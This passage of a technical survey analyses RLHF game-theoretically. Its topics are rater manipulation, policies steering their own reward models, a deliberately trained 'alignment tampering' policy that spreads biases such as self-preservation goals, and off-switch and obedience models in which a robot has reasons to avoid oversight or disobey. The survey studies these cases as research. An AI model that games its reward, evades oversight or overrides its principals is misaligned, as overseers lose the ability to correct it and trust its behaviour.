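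Whether the incentive at finite precision is real depends on why raters vote inconsistently. Under these definitions, a rater who always picks the response they slightly prefer is exaggerating, because an honest rater would sometimes pick the other. But if the inconsistency comes from misjudging the responses, a rater cannot remove it by deciding to. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as a change of weights, not of individual labels, partly to separate manipulation from the correction of random errors.

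The two papers are compatible because the impossibility theorem rules out only those strategyproof methods that always serve the group well. If every rater labels the same mix of questions, the lottery in the deterministic limit is a random dictatorship, which Gibbard's theorem allows. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case welfare loss is unbounded. For example, suppose one rater prefers A by 10 and nine prefer B by 1 each. A is better for the group by 1, but the lottery chooses B 90% of the time. Measured against a coin toss, the group's benefit is 0.5 if A is always chosen and −0.4 under the lottery. The $1/k$ guarantee for random dictatorship does not apply because benefits measured this way can be negative.

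The papers also differ in the choices they give the policy. Gibbard-Satterthwaite applies only when a rule can produce three or more outcomes, and each question in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues has two. They prove that settling each question separately is strategyproof under any rule in which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely, such as majority vote. This result relies on the questions being separate, just as the median's strategyproofness relies on the box assumption.

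A language model chooses among a vast number of responses to each prompt, and strong optimisation pushes it towards the one with the highest fitted reward. The lottery result does not cover this case. Suppose five raters who always vote consistently each compare every pair of four responses once. Three rank the responses A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins 13 votes and B wins 12, so A gets the highest reward. If one of the two who prefer B votes as if A were the worst response, A drops to 11 votes and B gets the highest reward. Raters can therefore manipulate RLHF that moves to the highest-scoring response, even in the deterministic limit.

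Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how much total welfare random dictatorship loses on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the highest possible total welfare, because none had a strongly opposed minority like the one in the worst case. The loss was smaller where raters agreed more. Some chatbot raters still did worse than they would have under a coin toss, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare.

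## Policies that shape the data their reward model is retrained on

In *iterative RLHF*, a policy can influence the reward model that scores it. The developer repeats the whole training cycle with new comparisons of the current policy's responses, to keep the reward model accurate for those responses. But the policy also determines which of the reward model's errors raters can correct. If the policy never produces a certain kind of response, raters never vote on it, and a reward model that underrates it may continue to do so.

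### Who leads and who follows

Papers that treat this loop as a Stackelberg game disagree about which player moves first. Makar-Limanov and colleagues make the policy the leader. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a later method, SPAC, that keeps this order. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) also use it in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They reason that if the developer trains the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates, the reward model's parameters are a response to the data the policy generated.

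Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reverse the order in *PARL* by making the reward designer the leader. The designer anticipates which policy a reward will produce and evaluates that policy. They object that standard RLHF fits the reward as if the comparisons were fixed, although the comparisons come from a policy that the reward shaped.

In their version of RLHF, the designer maximises the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the raters' choices, over comparisons that the resulting policy generates. Taken literally, this objective is flawed because the designer can also raise it by inducing a policy whose comparisons are easy to predict. The best possible average is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ if the two responses are always equally good, but rises to $-0.20$ if one of them always gets 95% of the votes. The designer would therefore favour a policy that mixes good and bad responses.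 The general framework allows other objectives, which need not have this flaw.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses two policies, a leader and a follower that improves on the leader's response, and has no reward model.

The choice of leader determines whose foresight a paper studies. In ordinary iterative RLHF, neither side has foresight, because each responds to the other's latest move as if it were fixed. If the process settles with each side best responding to the other, it has reached a Nash equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues ask how this equilibrium differs from the outcome when the policy accounts for its effect on the next reward model.

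### The gradient of a policy with foresight

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\phi$ those of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues begin with a simplified case in which each response gets a label equal to its true reward $r(y)$. Leaving out the prompt, the developer fits the reward model by minimising

$$L(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(y;\phi)\big], \qquad \ell(y;\phi) = \tfrac12\big(\hat r_\phi(y) - r(y)\big)^2,$$

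usually with a small penalty on large parameters. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the result. The policy's payoff after the refit is

$$F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),$$

where $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual training objective, the average score minus the KL penalty.

The policy affects $F$ directly, through its choice of responses, and indirectly, through $\phi^*$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta J + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J.$$

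The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* gradient.

To calculate it, we need to know how the fitted parameters move when the policy changes. At the best fit, $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L = 0,$$

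where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$. The policy enters $L$ only through the probabilities of the responses, so $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top]$. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\big[I(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\big], \qquad I(y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi^*).$$

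Statisticians call $I(y)$ an *influence function*. It measures how the fitted parameters shift per unit of extra weight on $y$ in the training data.

The remaining factor, $\nabla_\phi J$, is the average $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi\hat r_\phi(y)]$, since the KL term does not contain $\phi$. The ordinary policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\hat r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ minus the KL part, which has the same form as the steering term, so the two add up to

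$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y) + \langle \bar g, I(y)\rangle\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big] - \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A policy with foresight therefore behaves as if its reward were $\hat r(y) + \langle\bar g, I(y)\rangle$. The extra term is positive if adding more of $y$ to the data would raise the average score of the policy's responses.

For example, suppose the reward model gives every response the same score $\phi$. The best fit $\phi^*$ is the policy's average true reward, and the ordinary policy gradient contains no signal because all responses score the same. Here $\bar g$ and $H$ are both 1 and $I(y) = r(y) - \phi^*$, so the effective reward is $\phi^* + r(y) - \phi^* = r(y)$. The foresighted policy still optimises the true reward, because better responses raise the common score at the next refit.

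The same is true of any reward model fitted by squared error whose output includes a freely adjustable constant. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to that constant is zero, which means that $\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}[r]$ over the policy's responses. Substituting this into $F$ gives

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

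which is the objective the developer would have chosen with full knowledge of the true reward. It is a stronger conclusion than the one Gauthier and colleagues draw, which is that accounting for steering can improve alignment where ordinary training fails.

### Alignment collapse

Ordinary iterative RLHF omits the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the developer refits the reward model on those responses. They describe this feedback as reinforcing the errors in their abstract, but in an appendix they describe the reward model correcting one error after the policy has already shifted to another. In the one case they solve exactly, the policy converges to the wrong point.

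In that case the policy's output is a point $y$ in space, the reward model scores it as $w\cdot y$, and a cost of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. The true reward is a bell-shaped function of $y$. The policy's best response is $y = w/\beta$, and refitting the reward model on that single point rescales $w$ without changing its direction. A policy that starts in the wrong direction can therefore never reach the peak of the true reward. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy also stops beyond the best point on the line along $w$.

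The overshoot can be large. In their simulation of a similar problem, true reward peaks at 10 at a distance of 3.46 from the origin, and $\beta = 0.2$. Without weight decay, a policy that starts in exactly the right direction comes to rest at 4.99, where its true reward is 5.0. A policy with foresight would stop at 3.35, with a true reward of 9.96. The reward model correctly predicts the true reward at the ordinary policy's resting point, so refitting there has no error to correct. But the model also wrongly predicts that going further would raise true reward, and data from a single point cannot correct that slope.

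If the reward model can match the true reward exactly, prediction errors vanish, and so do the influence functions and the steering term. Collapse in this theory therefore requires a reward model that fits badly. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a ten-dimensional version of the problem. Their reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, which they refitted over 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. When they enlarged the layers to 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping every past sample also let the ordinary policy approach the peak, but enlarging the memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help.

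Keeping old data also worked best with language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did far better than those trained on only the latest round or on a fixed-size sample. Over-optimisation tended to shrink each round, although gains diminished after the third and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy was robust, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The reward models had at most 160 million parameters, far fewer than the gold model, so a small reward model does not always lead to collapse, at least within four rounds.

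### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which restores the missing term by adding a correction, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the score of each response. They give three versions, shown here for squared error.

| Version | Correction for response $y$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g, I(y)\rangle$ | The inverse of $H$ and the label of $y$ |
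| Relaxed | $-(\hat r(y) - r(y))\,\lVert\nabla_\phi\hat r(y)\rVert^2$ | The label of $y$ |
| Lookahead | $\hat r_t(y) - \hat r_{t-1}(y)$ | Two successive reward models |

The exact version is impractical for a large network because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. The relaxed version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score. The corrected score is then a weighted average of the learned and true rewards, $(1-k)\,\hat r + k\,r$, where $k = \gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi\hat r(y)\rVert^2$. For a response with a learned score of 3 and a true reward of 1, the corrected score is 2 at $k = 0.5$, 1 at $k = 1$, and −1 at $k = 2$. Too large a coefficient therefore pushes the scores of overrated responses below their true rewards.

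The lookahead version doesn't need the true reward because it uses the change in the reward model's score during training. One gradient step on $y$ with step size $\eta$ changes the score of $y$ by about $-\eta(\hat r - r)\lVert\nabla_\phi\hat r\rVert^2$, which is proportional to the relaxed correction. If $\eta\lVert\nabla_\phi\hat r\rVert^2$ is 0.1, the score in the example falls from 3 to 2.8, and this drop of 0.2 indicates an error of 2. In practice, the method is applied to new responses that the reward model has not just trained on, so it is only an approximation. For comparisons, both versions replace the error $\hat r - r$ with the reward model's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that $y$ wins minus the raters' probability.

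In the ten-dimensional problem, the relaxed version converged close to the peak in runs with five random seeds. The derivation assumes that $H$ is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction), but Gauthier and colleagues found that it was not at any of the 81 points they checked. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that uses the inverse of $H$, with an average cosine of 0.956.

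Their language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, on 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight short answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preferences for refitting the reward model, and the relaxed version also used it to correct the scores of all eight answers. The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers.

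| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is fragile. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All training runs used a single random seed, so the tests do not account for variation between runs. However, the lookahead estimate of overconfidence had the right sign about 93% of the time, which supports the approximation.

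The relaxed result is clearer but harder to interpret, because the relaxed version used the frozen model's preferences on all eight answers, while ordinary RLHF used them only on the answer it had already selected. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare the relaxed version with a policy that picks the answer the frozen model prefers, so the extra information alone may explain much of the gain.

The frozen model's preferences are also an odd substitute for human preferences. Its "true reward" for an answer is the average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, up to a constant and some clipping. Since the policy started as the same model, the correction favours text typical of the starting policy, much as a stronger KL penalty might. The paper does not compare the trained policies with the untrained one, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary RLHF made the policy worse.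 In some of the published examples, the relaxed policy declined to answer, which may have helped with a judge instructed to penalise confident falsehoods.

### When the new labels are biased too

The theory assumes that each refit uses labels equal to the true reward. If raters lean by $b(y)$, the labels are $r + b$, and the same argument gives

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y) + b(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

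The foresighted policy thus ends up behaving as an ordinary policy would if its reward model had learned the raters' bias perfectly. Foresight removes the reward model's errors in predicting the raters' judgments, but not the raters' own errors.

Foresight can even make the outcome worse when the labels are biased. Suppose the raters in the business-plan example provide the labels, and the crude reward model gives every response the same score. An ordinary policy that starts out flattering half the time gets no signal from this model, so it continues to flatter half the time. A foresighted policy follows the labels, so with strong optimisation it flatters almost every time.

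The relaxed version can also undo a developer's earlier work. Suppose careful curation has produced a reward model that scores the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 0.5. Ordinary raters then label the flattering answer 1.5, so the correction treats its score as 1 too low. At $k = 0.6$, the flattering answer's corrected score is 1.1, which puts it above the accurate answer before the reward model has changed. The lookahead version would also give the flattering answer a bonus as refitting raised its score.

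### When steering the reward model pays

Even with unbiased labels, a policy with foresight may gain by inflating its future scores. Gauthier and colleagues describe the optimal policy as naturally self-correcting, but also note that the exact term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overestimating them. The policy can inflate its scores only if it can change the difference between its average score after the refit and its average label. With squared error and a free constant, that difference is always zero, so inflation is impossible.

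Comparisons offer no such protection, because they determine only the gaps between scores. Suppose the developer compares the policy's responses with a reference response R, whose true reward is 0. The policy can give a good response A, worth 1, or a terrible response B, worth −5. The reward model keeps a separate score for each response, and a very weak penalty on squared scores makes them sum to zero, which sets their overall level.

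| Policy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of R | Policy's average score | Policy's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A 99% of the time, B 1% | 2.33 | −3.67 | 1.33 | 2.27 | 0.94 |

When the policy occasionally gives B, a terrible answer, B's score falls and the penalty raises the other two scores. The policy's average score more than quadruples while its true reward falls. The pairwise version of the theory maximises this raw score, so the exact correction would reward the trick. Subtracting the reference response's average score would remove the incentive, because the policy would then get 1 for always giving A and 0.94 for occasionally giving B instead. The relaxed version would not reward the trick either, because it counts only a response's effect on its own score, and the trick depends on B's effect on A's score.

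### Alignment tampering

A policy without foresight can also distort its reward model, even if the raters judge every pair correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study policies whose better responses also carry some unwanted feature. Raters choose the better response, but their votes do not record why, so the reward model learns to reward the feature along with the quality. This can happen without the policy being aware of its training, although the term "tampering" suggests intent.

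For their main experiment, they deliberately trained such a policy, a 7-billion-parameter model. On prompts containing "can you", it would give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" repeatedly or a poor, often harmful answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When 20 people ranked answers to 1,000 prompts the same way, the shares were 36.1% and 1.3%.

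When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher in 79.4% of cases, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases. On test prompts, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% with best-of-16 sampling. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset contain the trigger phrase, so the mentions must have spread to many prompts without it.

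Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with nine other biases, and all nine increased:

- propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike
- self-preservation, resource acquisition or cognitive enhancement, goals that an AI system might pursue as a means to other ends

The keyword also became more common with four outside reward models that were not trained on this policy's data and that scored answers without the keyword higher when all else was similar. The policy's "AI" answers still scored higher because they were better, which by the covariance rule is enough to make the keyword more common. A bias could therefore grow without any error in the ratings or in how the reward model treats the feature.

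How far the bias grows depends on how strongly the feature correlates with quality. When the answers mentioning "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11% to 33%. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. Biased comparisons can also affect a policy that lacks this link. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models against reward models fitted to the tampered data, and the keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test that mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data, the bias began to grow when those pairs made up 5% of the total.

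Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did not solve the problem. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the keyword's frequency still reached 100%. It reached only 59% with InfoRM, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and 67% with RRM, which adds artificial comparisons to break misleading associations. But the policies trained with InfoRM and RRM beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

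Iterative RLHF also gave a mixed result. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, but much more slowly by the fifth. By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in 65% of the training pairs, up from 3%. The reward model learns about quality from such pairs but nothing about the keyword, so they dilute the misleading pairs. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

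Hahm and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between removing the bias and keeping the quality. That trade-off largely results from the experiment's design, because the good answers in the policy's special training all mentioned "AI" and the answers without it were deliberately bad. A defence that discouraged the keyword therefore left the policy with few good answers to learn from. Adding good answers without the keyword from another source might remove the trade-off, but the paper does not test this.

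Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a policy's responses to a prompt fall into two clusters with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and 2 for an ordinary one, but more than half of the 50 did not contain the trigger. They say it is an open question whether standard training alone ever produces such a strong link between bias and quality.

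## Policies that allow for the rater's mistakes

A policy with foresight predicts the reward model's errors but still takes the raters' judgements as its goal. A policy could instead treat each judgement as evidence about the goal and allow for the chance that the rater is wrong. This would require some information about the rater's mistakes, which the ratings alone may not provide.

### Feedback as evidence

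*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$, updates it after each of the human's actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief. Researchers now call these *assistance games*. They remove the conflict of interest found in ordinary principal-agent problems, and the only remaining difficulty is hidden information, which here the principal holds.

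RLHF fits a score to the raters' votes and uses it as the objective, whereas a policy in an assistance game treats the votes only as evidence about the objective. In the business-plan example, raters choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 in its favour. A policy that accounts for their overrating flattery by 1.5 would infer that the accurate answer is better by 1, and give that answer.

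The human's best strategy changes too. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person considered only the value of their own two items, they would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. A rater in such a game would sometimes vote for a response they like slightly less because the policy learns more from that vote. A reward model trained on the assumption that every vote is a plain preference would misinterpret it.

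These games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can base its decisions on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, without remembering the whole history, but planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work covered games with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for a class of games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, but describes general planning over beliefs as still too slow to run during an interaction.

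*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms for learning to play over $T$ rounds. The total shortfall from about 63% of the best achievable value grows as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the two players agree on a code beforehand. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and 4 times as many with it. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which paid raters are unlikely to do.

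With several raters, the policy also has to determine whose reward counts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that people with different goals may act strategically to mislead the robot. It studies a game in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own payoffs, so a misleading choice lowers their payoff. An RLHF rater who casts a misleading vote usually suffers no such loss.

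### Deferring to a human who errs

Even a policy that shares the human's goal may have reason to bypass a human who can err. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The human knows the action's value $U$, but the robot does not, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, because the human blocks it only when $U$ is negative.

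Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting alone yields $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average, while deferring to a perfect human yields 0.7. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$ in either case, deferring yields

$$0.7(1-q) - 0.3q = 0.7 - q.$$

Deferring is therefore better only if $q$ is below 0.3. In general, when the action is good with probability $p$ above one half, acting alone yields $2p-1$ and deferring yields $p-q$, so deferring is better only if the human's error rate $q$ is below $1-p$, the robot's error rate when it acts alone.

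A robot that overestimates its own accuracy will defer too rarely. If it estimates $p$ at 0.95 when $p$ is 0.7, and the human errs 10% of the time, it will act alone and get an expected payoff of 0.4, when it could have had 0.6 by deferring.

The direction of the human's errors also matters. If the human approves everything, deferring is worth 0.4, the same as acting alone. If the human blocks every bad action but also half the good ones, deferring is worth only 0.35. This robot therefore has a reason to avoid oversight by raters who are too suspicious, but not by raters who are too easily pleased.

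Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Such a human allows the action with probability $h(U) = \sigma(cU)$, like a Bradley-Terry rater comparing it with doing nothing. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a standard identity gives $\mathbb{E}[U h(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[h(U)] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)]$. Subtracting what the robot could get without the human leaves

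$$\Delta = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override}),$$

where an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of decisions that respond to the action's real value, and the second is what the overrides would cost if they were random.

With $\mu = 1$ and $s = 1$, deferring to a perfect human adds 0.08 to the expected payoff, but deferring to a human with precision $c = 1$ reduces it by 0.13. Doubling the standard deviation $s$ to 2 turns that loss into a gain of 0.21, so a more uncertain robot has more reason to defer to the same fallible human.

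In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced that value, especially when the robot had many options. They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem so that chance draws $U$ from a distribution both players know. This is a strong assumption when the robot's beliefs come from flawed ratings.

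### Departing from orders

People usually give a policy many instructions, and the policy can use earlier ones to judge whether the latest is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or choose another action. The paper defines the *autonomy advantage* as how much more reward the robot gets on average than it would by always obeying. If the robot's model of the human is right and it picks the best action under its average belief about the reward, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and better if the human is not perfectly rational.

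For example, suppose a person repeatedly orders one of two actions whose values differ by 1, and orders the better one 73% of the time. An obedient robot loses 0.27 per order on average, while a robot that infers the person's preference from many orders loses almost nothing. If the person orders the better action only 62% of the time, the second robot can eventually gain 0.38 per order over the obedient one, but it needs more orders to learn which action is better.

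RLHF gets the same benefit by pooling votes, since strong optimisation makes the policy almost certain to give an answer that wins 73% of them. But this helps only if the majority is right. In the business-plan example, a policy that copied a random rater's vote would give the accurate answer 38% of the time, while one that inferred that raters prefer flattery would almost never give it. The autonomy advantage is then −0.38, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret".

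They also examine a robot that misjudges how precisely the human chooses. If the robot fits the reward by maximum likelihood, an error in the assumed precision multiplies every estimated reward by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. If the robot instead averages over a prior distribution, the ranking can change. The maximum-likelihood result does not fully carry over to RLHF, because rescaling the reward changes its weight relative to the KL penalty.

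Leaving out a feature the human cares about does more damage than including an irrelevant one. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, with a reward based on ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than obedient robots. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and its advantage over an obedient robot still approached the maximum. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

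They propose a test for missing features. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot should almost always agree with the human, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. If the robot often finds no such weights, its model probably lacks a feature. They had the robot obey its first ten orders while it ran this test, and keep obeying if the model failed. This improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

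A rater's bias toward flattery would pass this test, because a reward model with a feature for praise can fit votes for flattering answers as a preference. Making the model more complex may therefore only help it fit the bias. The theory assumes that the human's errors are random, but Milli and colleagues note that real people's errors are not.

### Many explanations for the same ratings

A policy can correct for a systematic bias $b$ only if it can separate $b$ from the true reward $r$. Ratings reveal only the sum $r + b$, and any proposed true reward fits the ratings if it is paired with a suitable bias. The table lists four explanations of the 62% vote for flattery.

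| Explanation | True advantage of flattery | How raters vote | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge correctly | 0.5 | Bradley-Terry with precision 1 | Flattering |
| Praise sways raters | −1 | Bradley-Terry after adding 1.5 for praise | Accurate |
| Raters have no preference | 0 | Flattering 62% of the time by habit | Neither |
| Raters choose what they dislike | −0.5 | Bradley-Terry with precision −1 | Accurate |

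All four explanations predict the same votes, no matter how many the developer collects. The last one does so because $\sigma(cg) = \sigma((-c)(-g))$, so reversing both people's preferences and the way they act on them has no observable effect.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

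The loss from guessing wrong can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The theorem resembles the floor in the two-world argument, but it covers every possible reward function, while the two-world argument needs only two.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

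When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour $\pi$, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces $\pi$.

Three uninformative explanations come close to this limit. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves according to $\pi$. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the person always maximises it. In the third, that reward is negated and the person always minimises it. Each needs only a program for $\pi$ and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation must also specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they would pay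 for chocolate and why it shifts their price for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their conjecture that the realistic explanation is probably longer. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the way the person acts on it barely changes the length of any explanation, including the right one.

They consider several replies:

- Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language the right explanation would be the shortest. But choosing that language requires already knowing the explanation.
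- Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the uninformative explanations, because they run about as fast as the behaviour they reproduce.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But one could combine them, using one for some situations and another for the rest.

A more practical reply is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour that they could not have learned from observation alone. They expect that a few such assumptions plus enough data could determine the rest.

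RLHF developers already make one such assumption. By using the Bradley-Terry model with positive precision, they assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. This rules out the last two rows of the table but leaves the first two possible. The first is simpler because it needs no extra number for the effect of praise, so a developer who prefers the simplest reward model will conclude that the raters were right.

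### Information that breaks the tie

A developer can choose between the remaining explanations by collecting judgements that the suspected bias cannot affect. Suppose experts who have time to study the business plans prefer the accurate answer 73 times in 100. The fitted gap is 1 in favour of accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.23. If ordinary raters show a gap of 0.5 in favour of the flattering answer, the estimated bias is 1.5, and the developer can subtract it from the scores of other flattering answers.

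That step assumes the bias is the same elsewhere. On prompts where praise sways raters by only 0.3, subtracting 1.5 would leave a bias of 1.2 against praise. Developers of newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length in this way. Audits therefore need to cover each kind of prompt on which the bias may differ.

A small audit can still outweigh any number of ordinary votes. Suppose a policy initially gives a 10% probability to the explanation that praise sways raters and 90% to the explanation that they judge correctly. Ordinary votes never change these probabilities, because they are equally likely under both explanations. An independent expert would choose the accurate answer with probability 73% under the first explanation and 38% under the second. If the expert chooses it three times in a row, the probability of bias rises from 10% to 45%. The policy then switches to the accurate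 answer, which has the higher expected reward once the probability of bias exceeds one third, because it is worth 1 under either explanation, while the flattering answer is worth 1.5 only if the raters were right.

Later outcomes can play the same role as experts, as in hindsight feedback, though only where the consequences become visible.

A developer can also measure an error directly. For example, raters could compare two answers with the same content, one with added praise. If the version with praise wins 82% of the votes, praise adds 1.5 to its score. The experiment does not show whether this is a bias, because encouragement may have real value to the user. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as excessive weight on the near future. With that approach, a researcher can correct the biases included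 in the model but may mistake any other bias for a preference.

Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to charm him. If she called because her cards gave her a good chance of winning, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence suggested she would probably lose, she wants him to win. To tell which, the observer must interpret Alice's thoughts correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice one could observe what she does when she knows Bob's hand, which is close to what an expert audit does for raters.

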